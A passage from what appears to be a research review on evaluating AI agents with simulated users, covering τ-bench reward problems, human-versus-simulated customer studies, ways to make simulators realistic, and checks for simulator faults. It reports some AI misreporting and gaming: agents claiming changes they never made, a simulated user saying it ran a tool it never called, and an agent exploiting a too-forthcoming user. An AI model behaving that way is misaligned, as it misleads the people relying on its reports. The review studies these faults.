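All the success rates so far come from τ-bench's reward, which was only weakly related to whether Zhou and colleagues' participants thought the agent had succeeded. The participants rated about 67% of the conversations with a reward of 1 as successful, compared with 70.6% of those with a reward of 0. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

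Part of the mismatch comes from how the survey classifies refusals. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the company's rules forbid, and the agent earns the reward by refusing. One survey option was that the task had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer had a reward of 1. Both results are correct in these conversations, because the customer didn't get what they wanted but the agent was right to refuse.

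In other cases the participant may have believed an agent that said it had made a change when it hadn't, as the panel in GAUGE did. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study had more information than the panel, because the interface showed them some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, but they still couldn't inspect the final database.

As the audit by Kirgis and colleagues showed, the reward is sometimes wrong. Princeton HAL reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on the *Benchmark* page of its agent leaderboard, and excludes these tasks from a cleaned version of the test. In some of them, the requested flight is in the past. The shop tasks have errors too. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose expected answer exchanges an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Other instructions tell the customer to pay with "the credit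 card" when the account has several.

Experts don't always agree on whether an expected answer is wrong. In one airline task, the expected answer is for the agent to send a customer $150 in compensation for a delay without changing or cancelling the booking. Cuadron and colleagues consider this a plain error, because the policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers the rule ambiguous and the expected answer a lenient reading of it. Three models made a total of 12 attempts at one task that depends on this rule, and every attempt failed.

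These faults affect the two studies differently. The 24 airline tasks make up 15% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks and none of Seshadri and colleagues'. Cao also found no shop task in which an ambiguous policy affected the result, partly because the shop's tools reject most invalid changes. But the hardest group in *Lost in Simulation* contains the tasks that failed in all five runs, and tasks with a wrong or ambiguous answer are especially likely to be among them. If an instruction is ambiguous, GPT-4o may make the same wrong choice every time, while some people happen to make the expected one. That could explain part of people's 30.8% success rate.

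Both studies gave people and simulated users the same tasks, which protects the comparison only against faults that affect both groups equally. An impossible task lowers both success rates without adding to the gap between them, but a vague instruction can widen or hide the gap if passing depends on how the customer interprets it.

### Paid participants as customers

The people in both studies were acting out a description of somebody else's problem, much as the simulated users did, and had no money or purchase at stake. Giving both kinds of customer the same goal makes the comparison fair, but acting introduces mistakes that real customers wouldn't make.

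Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They attributed 62% of the failures with human customers to the customer and 24% to the agent, compared with 40% and 49% in simulation. They conclude that simulation overemphasizes the agent's errors and hides the difficulties that arise with real users, such as misunderstandings and incomplete requests.

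Some of those difficulties would certainly occur in a real shop, where people give the wrong order number or misread a question. Others come from the experiment. For example, a participant who has to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat may forget the thermostat. τ-bench counts this as a failure by the agent, although the agent did everything it was asked to do. A real customer whose thermostat doesn't work would be much less likely to forget it, and could come back the next day. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of difficulty, so the human success rate of 45.2% may be lower than the agent would achieve with real customers.

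Other features of the design have the opposite effect. Paid participants have a reason to stay until the end, whereas a customer can give up and phone the shop. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the part well and taken the survey seriously. They checked the screening against one researcher's verdicts on 51 conversations. The researcher agreed with 34 of the 36 that GPT-5 accepted, but GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that the researcher considered good enough. Removing careless participants is sensible, but the screening may also remove people who were confused in the way that customers are, which would make the human success rate too high.

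Seshadri and colleagues describe no such screening, but they made their tasks easier to act out by removing personality cues, asking participants to write naturally, and supplying an opening line with the customer's email address. Unlike the person with the air purifier, their participants didn't have to struggle to prove who they were. Because the agents and tasks also differed between the studies, the gap between the human success rates, 45.2% and 63.6%, doesn't show which group of people was more realistic.

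### From success rates to rankings

Both studies tested only one agent with people, so they show how far simulated success rates are from real ones, but not whether simulation ranks agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five simulated users. The order of the five on the User-Sim Index stayed the same, except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been almost tied, swapped places. However, this repeat compared simulated users rather than agents, and no people talked to the second agent.

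A comparison can give the same result with different simulated users even when the success rates change. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, with and without the chance to work with a simulated user. The agents gained from the user's help whichever model played the user, though the size of the gain varied. However, all of the simulated users were language models, and they may share the same faults. It is also easier to tell whether an agent benefits from help than to tell which of two good agents is better.

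The 14-point overstatement in Zhou and colleagues' study could distort a ranking of agents only if other agents' success rates dropped by different amounts with human users. The drop might be much smaller for an agent that is better at getting details from customers who answer in three words.

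## Making simulated users more like people, and what that gains

To make simulated users more realistic, some researchers train a model on what real users wrote. Others keep a general-purpose model and change its instructions, for example by giving it a real person's habits or restricting what it may reveal. Most of these studies measure how human the simulated user seems, and far fewer check whether the evaluation improves.

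### Training a model on the user's side

Language models usually learn to write the assistant's half of a conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes UserLM, a model trained to write the user's half. Real users make as little effort as possible at each turn and refine their request as they go. The paper reports that better assistants make worse simulated users. An evaluator who switches to a stronger model because it follows instructions more reliably may therefore get a less realistic user.

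In coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user. In one example, the prompted GPT-4o states a coding problem simply and directly, and the assistant solves it. UserLM paraphrases the same problem correctly, but the assistant fails. The UserLM paper treats the lower score as the better estimate, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. In the Sim2Real study, the agent did worse with models fine-tuned to imitate users than with people.

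Developers can also train a simulated user against a detector, a classifier for telling simulated messages from real ones. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer did this for conversational search, in which people look for information by chatting. They fine-tuned a small open model on real messages, then trained it for four more rounds. In each round, the model generated several candidate messages for every turn and was trained on the ones the detector selected as most human-looking.

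The detector scored 0.88 against the general-purpose model with its default prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The best of four prompting methods only reduced this to 0.84. The score fell to 0.45 after the first fine-tuning and was between 0.42 and 0.50 after the extra rounds of training against the detector. Ordinary fine-tuning on real messages therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the extra rounds added nothing measurable.

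Three people also read whole dialogues and tried to identify the simulated searcher. They correctly identified the default version in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. *AutoSim* interprets this as people being unable to tell the difference. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so the annotator who scored 4 evidently noticed a difference and mistook it for a sign of a real person. The human messages came from the organisers of a research benchmark, who may not write like ordinary searchers.

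### Checking how the user reacts to a bad agent

A simulated user could imitate recorded messages perfectly and still react wrongly to an agent unlike the one in the recordings. For ranking agents, this matters more than style. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a check that Google designed for this problem. Google collected more than 4,000 conversations about shopping for clothes, randomly assigning participants, without their knowledge, to either a helpful agent or a deliberately bad one that misread keywords and searched poorly. Participants later reviewed each turn and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been. The researchers can then train a simulated user only on conversations with the good agent and test whether it shows frustration with the bad one, as people did.

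They compared three simulated users based on Google's Gemini models, each of which had 300 conversations with each agent. The first had only written instructions and stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent. The second also received similar human conversations as examples at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the transcripts. Both became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, although neither had encountered the bad agent before. Meshi, Tennenholtz and Jeong (2026), in the *ConvApparel* conference paper, report that reinforcement learning with repeated critique produced a further large gain in realism.

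A detector still identified nearly all the simulated conversations, including those of the fine-tuned user, whose grammar was too good and turn-taking too regular. Those flaws probably matter less for ranking agents than the first user's endless patience. However, the two agents differed greatly in quality, so passing this check is weak evidence that a simulated user would react differently to two good agents.

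### Borrowing the habits of real users

A written profile works with any general-purpose model, whereas fine-tuning requires a large set of conversations and control of the model. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 instructions, each with examples in the person's own words. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", with the example "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the model how far to take a habit. In a test, the simulated user gets its goal from the task and its way of writing from the profile.

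To measure fidelity, Zhu, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o replay the user's part in 600 real conversations, with and without a profile. A judge model compared each replay with the original and decided whether the two users matched on five aspects. The average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3% with the profile. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, but the average for the other four aspects (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing) rose from 7% to 33%. Writing style improved least, to 26%, because GPT-4o had trouble writing untidily even when told to. Newer models do far better on this test. *MIMESIS* reports 80.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0 for its own small model, trained to play users.

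Some of the gain may come from the profile describing the conversation it was meant to help reproduce. Zhu, Tan and colleagues removed examples taken from the test conversation but kept the instructions. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile was based at least partly on that conversation.

They also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers in τ-bench, with six models playing the customer and GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the shop tasks. One customer model produced both the largest fall, 15.5 points in one set of tasks, and the largest rise, 7.3 points in the other, so neither average is clearly different from zero. Individual failures are more informative. One terse customer, who should have named two reservations, asked the agent to cancel them "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Another wanted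 compensation but wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", which the agent took as a request to cancel. Real customers could cause both failures, but the study had only one agent and no human participants, so it can't show whether profiles make a ranking of agents more accurate.

Realistic wording also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulated users real messages to draw on. This made the wording of 11 of 12 models more like that of real users, but didn't consistently improve how the models gave feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to real users in how often it repeated itself, although its style was only moderately similar to theirs.

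### Searching for less cooperative personas

Developers can also search automatically for personas that resemble real customers. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, begin with a short program that writes several personas for each task, using four traits (terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous). Simulated users with these personas talk to an agent. The program is then scored on how human the conversations seem to a detector and how well the personas cover the variety of real customers. The variety score keeps the search from settling on one type of customer. A language model reviews the best and worst conversations and edits the program, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

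The search replaced general traits with concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. When Chopra, Ghate and colleagues started the search with polite, trusting and patient personas, the results were about as human-like as when it started with difficult ones. This suggests that the search didn't find difficult customers just because of its starting traits.

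On shop tasks, the detector's average estimate of the probability that the user was human rose from 11% to 78%, compared with 95% for real people. The search had optimised this figure, so a blind test with human judges is better evidence. Sixteen annotators read 87 conversations and judged the user to be human 80.4% of the time for the new personas, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user. With so few conversations, the close match with real people is partly luck, but the gain over the standard user is large.

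### Making the agent earn the information

An agent can exploit a simulated user that is too forthcoming. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep asking whether the user had any more information. The simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its goal, so the agent never had to work out what it needed to know. The remedy was to train the agent with a stricter simulated user.

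*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has explicit rules for its simulated user, which reveals a detail only when a question asks for it precisely. Under these rules, a diner would mention needing wheelchair access if the booking system asked about access, but not if it asked "Anything else?" The rules give every system the same test and reward specific questions. They are probably too strict as a model of people, though, since many diners would mention wheelchair access in reply to "Anything else?"

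Precise questions are less useful to a companion chatbot, whose users may know exactly what is troubling them and not want to say it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, therefore make disclosure depend on how the chatbot behaves. The simulated user keeps a hidden trust level from 0 to 4, which limits what it may reveal:

$$\text{deepest disclosure} = \begin{cases} \text{surface facts} & \text{level} < 2 \\ \text{feelings} & 2 \le \text{level} < 4 \\ \text{deep vulnerability} & \text{level} = 4 \end{cases}$$

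The simulated user's trust rises to level 2 when the chatbot accurately reflects what the user feels, and to level 3 when it keeps this up for at least two exchanges. To reach level 4, the chatbot must also respond to a disclosed feeling without avoiding the subject or lecturing. Judging or lecturing the user lowers trust by one level and makes the user guarded about the topic. A bland reply lowers trust to level 1, so at level 4 it does more damage than a lecture, and it is hard to believe a real person would react this way.

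Liu and colleagues trained models on real conversations and on invented ones that follow these rules. They then had each of 100 personas talk to a supportive chatbot and to one that touched on sore points. They scored the difference in disclosure, where 1 means every persona revealed feelings only to the supportive chatbot and 0 means no difference on average. In English, an untrained model scored 0.14 and a trained one scored 0.68.

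The designers wrote the rules, and the evidence that people follow them is mixed. In Chinese, a model trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, while one trained only on the invented ones scored 0.61. In real conversations, users did share deep material more often after the chatbot had earned it under these rules. But when the judge model assessed the chatbot and the user in separate calls, earning more trust no longer clearly predicted how deeply the user would open up.

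### Instructions to behave badly get exaggerated

Many τ-bench instructions tell the customer to be upset, insistent or distraught. Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that models differ widely in how strongly they act out such instructions. Llama 3 70B, told to be extremely distraught, added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long with the emotional instructions as without them, and frustration words were eight times as common. Changing the model that plays the customer may therefore also change how difficult the customer is.

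Removing these instructions raised the average success rate in the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% but made almost no difference in the airline tasks. Zhu, Tan and colleagues conclude that the instructions add artificial difficulty. Exaggeration can't fully explain the increase, because the largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, which hardly exaggerated. Some of the removed instructions probably made the tasks harder in ways unrelated to theatrical wording. Evaluators who want a difficult customer can reduce the exaggeration by describing specific habits and giving examples, as the WildChat profiles do.

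### Profiles that carry the old outcome into a new conversation

Labels taken from finished conversations can carry the original assistant's faults into new conversations, and SimulatorArena's profiles may have this problem. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, work out how much this can distort an evaluation.

Their main example is a shopping agent that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. In the recorded conversations, the agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels every conversation with its outcome and trains a simulated customer to behave according to the label. Half of the simulated customers are then labeled "bought" and buy whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always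 recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that always recommends the worse item would sell to 20% of real customers but 50% of simulated ones. The best and worst possible agents would therefore rank equally in simulation.

Tennenholtz and colleagues derive the size of the bias for any conversation $c$ with $T$ turns:

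$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(c)}{P(c)} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_b(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{P_b(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)}\right]$$

Here $\hat z$ is the label, $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $u_t$ is the user's message and $a_t$ is the agent's reply. $P_b$ is for the recorded conversations, and the average is over the labels that $c$ might receive. Each fraction compares the probability of the label before and after the agent's reply. If replies don't affect the label, every fraction is 1 and there is no bias. For a purchase after the better recommendation, the fraction is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which turns the true 80% into 50%. The fractions multiply, so small biases can build up over a long conversation.

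Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. Developers can restrict profiles to traits that were fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's goal or general patience. They can have the simulated user update its mood at every turn, based only on what has happened so far. Or they can tell the simulator how the new agent behaves. The first two work well together, because a user who starts out calm but has little patience will get angry only if the agent gives cause. The researchers report that, in tests on two sets of dialogues, outcome labels distorted the conversations and made them less varied, and the remedies removed the bias.

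*TRACER* (2026) applies a simple version of the first remedy. It extracts the user's initial goal from a business conversation but forbids any hint of how the conversation ended, such as whether the user left contact details. This blocks the most obvious leak, but a model that reads the whole conversation may still describe the goal differently if the conversation ended badly.

Profiles can also cause simulated users to disclose information at the wrong time. In *MUSE* (2026), a lawyer wants help with promotional videos and only later mentions having recovered 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages for a friend. The first version of the profile listed this as background, so a simulated user would probably have mentioned it immediately. The revised version marks it as hidden and sets out a five-stage plan for the conversation. This fixes the early disclosure, but the plan may reflect how the original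 assistant replied. With a different assistant, the lawyer might have mentioned the case much sooner or never.

### Whether greater likeness improves the ranking

*AutoSim* and Zerhoudi's SimEval-IR toolkit, which share a first author, address this question directly, but only for search. Both use relevance assessments (judgements of which passages or documents answer a query) as their reference, rather than live users.

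*AutoSim* tests a simulated user against assessments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs an annual evaluation of conversational search. The researchers built twelve search systems of widely varying quality, had the simulated user rate the top five passages that each system returned, and ranked the systems by average rating. On the 2023 data, this ranking agreed with the one from the official assessments on the order of about 55 of the 66 pairs of systems (Kendall's tau of 0.66). On both the 2024 and 2025 data, the rankings agreed on about 63 pairs (tau of 0.91). Agreement was weaker among similar systems, at least in 2023, when tau was only 0.33 for the six closest in quality.

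The agreement didn't depend on the persona. When the researchers repeated the 2023 ratings, tau averaged 0.72 with a persona and 0.79 without one. They attribute the agreement to the language model's ability to judge relevance. Making the simulated user's messages more realistic didn't change the ranking either, because the ranking depends on the model's ratings of passages, not on the messages it writes. *AutoSim* is good evidence that a language model can judge search results, but it provides little evidence about systems whose replies change what the user does next.

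Realistic messages improved the estimate of how well a system serves its users. The researchers ran one search method on queries from real and simulated users and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the 2024 data, real users' queries averaged only 0.016. The default simulated user's score was 0.136 too high, while the fine-tuned user's was 0.014 too high, a difference that could be chance. Prompting for short messages still gave a score 0.087 too high, so length explained only part of the default user's error. Real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of the turns. On those turns, the default user's queries found something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned user's 14%. A team relying on the default user could launch a search system that fails most of its real users. On the easier 2023 data, though, none of the simulated users had a detectable bias.

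SimEval-IR compares several measures of realism with ranking agreement. The detector's score was almost useless, as described earlier, but two other measures correlated moderately with tau: the difference between real and simulated users in how far down the page they clicked ($r = -0.43$), and a distance between numerical summaries of whole sessions ($r = -0.40$). The correlations are negative because smaller distances, which mean greater realism, went with higher agreement. The two measures account for 18% and 16% of the variation in tau, respectively.

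Even these figures are less reliable than they seem. The 48 data points come from only four simulated searchers, on two datasets with six random seeds each. Both correlations were −0.75 on one dataset, but no distance measure had a significant correlation on the other. On that second dataset, the searcher whose habits were modelled on a language model's was the easiest to detect and the furthest from real users on every distance measure, yet it ranked 44 of 45 pairs of search engines correctly.

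Liu and colleagues ranked 12 companion chatbots with different simulated users and compared the results with the leaderboard of an existing benchmark. The ranking from their best simulated user matched the leaderboard almost perfectly (rho of 0.993). Leaving the details of the disclosure rules out of training moved at least one chatbot by three places, compared with one place when they reran the reference. Disclosure rules therefore affect the ranking, but the leaderboard also came from a simulated user with the same kind of rules, so the study can't show which ranking people would agree with. A prompted GPT-5.1 kept nearly the same order but scored every chatbot about half a point higher, which an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have missed.

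### What people thought of assistants trained on realistic users

The best evidence that realism helps comes from training. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues described earlier, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained original when it had been trained with a fine-tuned simulated user, but not when it had been trained with a simple role-playing model. In direct comparisons of the two trained assistants, people chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

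Chopra, Ghate and colleagues also tested trained agents with people. They fine-tuned one customer-service agent on conversations with the standard simulated customer and another on a mixture that included their less cooperative personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. This 7-point gap, which the paper presents as a 23% improvement, could easily be chance with so few chats. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is more suggestive of a real difference.

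Suh and colleagues also tried making the role-playing model more realistic by giving it either a real user's opening message or a persona, such as an impatient user. They tested all the resulting assistants with each simulated user and on WildBench, in which judge models check an assistant's reply in each of 1,024 real conversations against a list of requirements. Each column in the table is an assistant, named after the simulated user it trained on. Scores are out of 100, and the last row is the percentage of requirements met.

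| Test | Untrained | Simple role-player | Role-player, real opening | Role-player, persona | Fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |
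| WildBench (%) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 61.5 |

Both fine-tuned users and the role-player with personas rank the five assistants exactly as WildBench does. The simple role-player agrees with WildBench on seven of the ten pairs, reverses two and ties one, and it scores the four trained assistants within about a point of each other. This suggests that realism can improve a ranking, although WildBench relies on judge models and all five assistants are versions of the same small model. The second fine-tuned user, trained on a separate set of chats, is a useful check because none of the assistants had trained with it.

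Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only when it was fine-tuned on data from real users. Assistants trained with a fine-tuned user beat the original assistant on WildBench 67.9% of the time when the user model had 7 billion parameters and 75.0% when it had 32 billion. Larger and newer role-playing models brought no significant gain. The fine-tuned user's advantage was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, and too small to detect in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends much more on solving the problem than on how the assistant handles the user.

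People compared only three of the five assistants, so the human evidence on ranking is limited to three pairs. In tests with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on that user came out almost 10 points ahead of the one trained on the simple role-player, and people also preferred it. In tests with the simple role-player, the two were only 0.2 points apart. But tests with either simulated user showed a large improvement from training on the simple role-player, and as described earlier, people didn't notice that improvement.

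## Testing a simulated user for faults

A simulated user can write exactly as people do and still get its own task wrong, for example by asking for a table on Saturday when it should want one on Friday. Evaluators can find faults like this without recruiting anyone, because they wrote the instruction and can compare the conversation with it. Four checks cover most of what goes wrong:

| What to check | Example of a fault in the simulated diner | Likely effect on the booking system's score |
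|---|---|---|
| It keeps its goal and constraints | Asks for Saturday, or agrees to an upstairs table | Lowers it, because the final booking is wrong |
| It reveals only what it should | Mentions the wheelchair before the system asks | Raises it, because a system that never asks still passes |
| It reports only what it saw | Claims to have received a confirmation text that never came | Can go either way |
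| It stops at the right time | Says goodbye before the system has made the booking | Lowers it |

Published error rates vary widely. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, playing the customer in τ-bench's airline tasks, departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 conversations by volunteering information, contradicting the instructions, leaving out details or misreading its task. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, two annotators found that 4 of 194 conversations, or 2%, contained errors serious enough to make a correct agent fail, compared with the 13% that Barres and colleagues found in airline tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3% per reply. At that rate, about one in eight ten-reply conversations would contain an error.

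### Scoring the user separately from the agent

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, because the agent's success rate doesn't show whether the user followed its instruction. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models played the user in 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short list of criteria based on the user's instruction and the benchmark's general guidelines. One might be that the user doesn't give a phone number until the agent asks for it. Each criterion had to quote the passage it came from, and a second model reviewed the list. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

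The resulting User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of the $N$ conversations in which the user met every criterion:

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \mathbf{1}\{c_{ij} \text{ passes}\}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ for conversation $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of criteria that apply. The score is strict, since a simulated user that met each criterion 95% of the time would score only about 0.75 at the average of 5.7 criteria per task.

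| Model playing the user | Fidelity score | Agent's success (%) | Cost per conversation (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | 79.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.845 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 | 78.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.759 | 72.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.752 | 72.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.612 | 77.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.599 | 64.4 | 1.4 |

The agent's success rate ranged from 64% to 80% when only the simulated user changed. More expensive models weren't reliably more faithful as users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much as Gemma 31B but broke its instructions more often.

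The simulated user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded. The most common breach was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. One simulated telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number before the agent had asked for either. Users deviated from their goal in only 134 cases, but the agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average when they did, compared with 4 points lower when they disclosed too much. Harder tasks may account for some of the 52 points, since the comparison is between different tasks. Even so, an evaluator who watches only the success rate might notice a user that abandons its goal but would probably miss one that discloses too much.

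Early disclosure gave the agent less to do. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions when the user had disclosed too much. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Many real customers would open with their name and number, and Jain and Sandhu measure whether the simulated user follows the benchmark's instructions, not whether it behaves realistically. But a benchmark meant to test whether an agent collects information can't do so if the user volunteers it.

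The single score also combines very different kinds of user. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6 35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. Gemma 26B was more likely to make things up. In one conversation it told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so, and in another it said a picture message had gone through when the last check had failed.

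The grading is less certain. In the telecom tasks, a program can check whether the user made the required changes to the phone. The user missed at least one required change in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those 54 the judge had passed the user on every criterion. The agent may never have requested the change in some of these, but in 20 conversations the judge had applied a directly relevant criterion and passed the user on it. Opus 4.8 wrote and applied the criteria, and only one of the two researchers checked a sample by hand.

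### How the user's mistakes change the agent's score

A simulated user's mistakes can help or hinder the agent, and for ranking agents this matters as much as how severe the mistakes are. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses a judge model to label serious user errors by whether they helped or hindered the agent, although its charts combine the two.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer-facing agents, includes an example of a simulated user that was too helpful. Two simulated customers tried to return an item to the same shop. One volunteered account details that the agent hadn't asked for, and the return went through. The other gave only the order number, as requested, and the agent decided that the order didn't exist, when it should have asked a follow-up question to verify the account. An evaluator using only the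 first customer would have missed this fault.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call an agent's success "illusory" if the simulated user broke the rules during the conversation. They revived the agenda used by simulators in the 2000s, but had a language model update it and then write the user's message. A judge model checked each conversation for 12 kinds of fault. With five simpler designs, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes were illusory, compared with 34% with the agenda. These rates are higher than Jain and Sandhu's 24.4%, perhaps because the 12 checks include formatting and most of the models playing the user were smaller.

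A simulated user's mistakes can also make the agent fail, so the agent's real success rate isn't necessarily lower than the measured one. When a large Qwen model played the shop customer, replacing τ²-bench's standard user with the agenda raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4%. In the airline tasks, the same change lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4%, so no fixed correction could have worked for both.

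The number of mistakes a simulated user makes can also depend on the agent, which threatens rankings more directly. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated traveller long lists of bookings with fallbacks, such as five car models to request in order until one was available. A script decided which requests would succeed. The same Qwen model, playing the traveller, followed its instructions in 62.8% of 500 workflows when the assistant reported only which booking had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The repetition helped the traveller keep track of what it had already tried.

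The two assistants differed only in how they worded their replies, but a benchmark that scored the final bookings would have given the terse one a much lower score. Some of that penalty might be fair, since people also lose track when an assistant tells them little. But people can look at their own list, and few would have one averaging 929 words. When Teja and colleagues had the model keep notes on what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next, it scored between 90.6% and 96.0% with all five styles of assistant they tested. When the notes left out the outcomes and recorded only which options the model had tried and which remained, the score fell to 35.0%, because the simulated traveller often booked a taxi and then kept requesting the other cars. Full notes also made the smallest model they tested perform worse, so evaluators should check that the notes help the model they choose.

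### Planting faults on purpose

An evaluator who uses a judge model to look for faults also needs to know whether the judge would find them. Lu and colleagues have a judge check whether each of the simulated user's messages is consistent with its goal, its profile and what it is supposed to know. All 12 combinations of model, agent and simulator design they tried scored above 92% on all three checks. Scores this high make it hard to tell a good simulated user from a mediocre one. They also don't always match human ratings. For an education agent, one design scored 99.7% for consistency with its goal, but two human annotators gave it the lowest average rating of the three designs, 2.16 out of 3.

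Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested checks for faults in simulated users by planting faults. They started with real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps or games. A language model wrote a profile of each person, and GPT-5.6 Terra used the profile to play that person in a new conversation. They ran each conversation twice with the same opening message, files and agent, once normally and once with a planted fault, such as an instruction to approve broken work.

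The two runs form a pair. If $s(x_i^C)$ is the score that a check gives to the normal run of pair $i$ and $s(x_i^p)$ is its score for the faulty run, the average drop over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( s(x_i^C) - s(x_i^p) \right)$$

The check detects the fault if the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies entirely above zero. Comparing runs of the same session largely cancels out differences in difficulty between sessions. It also avoids the need for a correct answer at every turn, which doesn't exist when a new agent replies differently from the original. For checks that apply to a whole set of conversations, the researchers repeatedly sampled 100 sessions and compared the normal set with the faulty set.

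Three suites of checks, adapted from SimulatorArena, VISTA and the coding-agent benchmark SWE-Together, were tested on ten planted faults. A suite counted as catching a fault if any of its checks caught it.

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied because the original agent was bad | Caught | Caught | Caught |
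| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| States every requirement at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Forgets its constraints | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Changes its writing style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Helps the agent debug | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
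| Total caught | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The suite that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed caught all ten planted faults. It measures whether the simulated user ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each keeps the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. The researchers sorted the faults into the same three categories, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else. Together, the three older suites would have caught every fault except favouritism.

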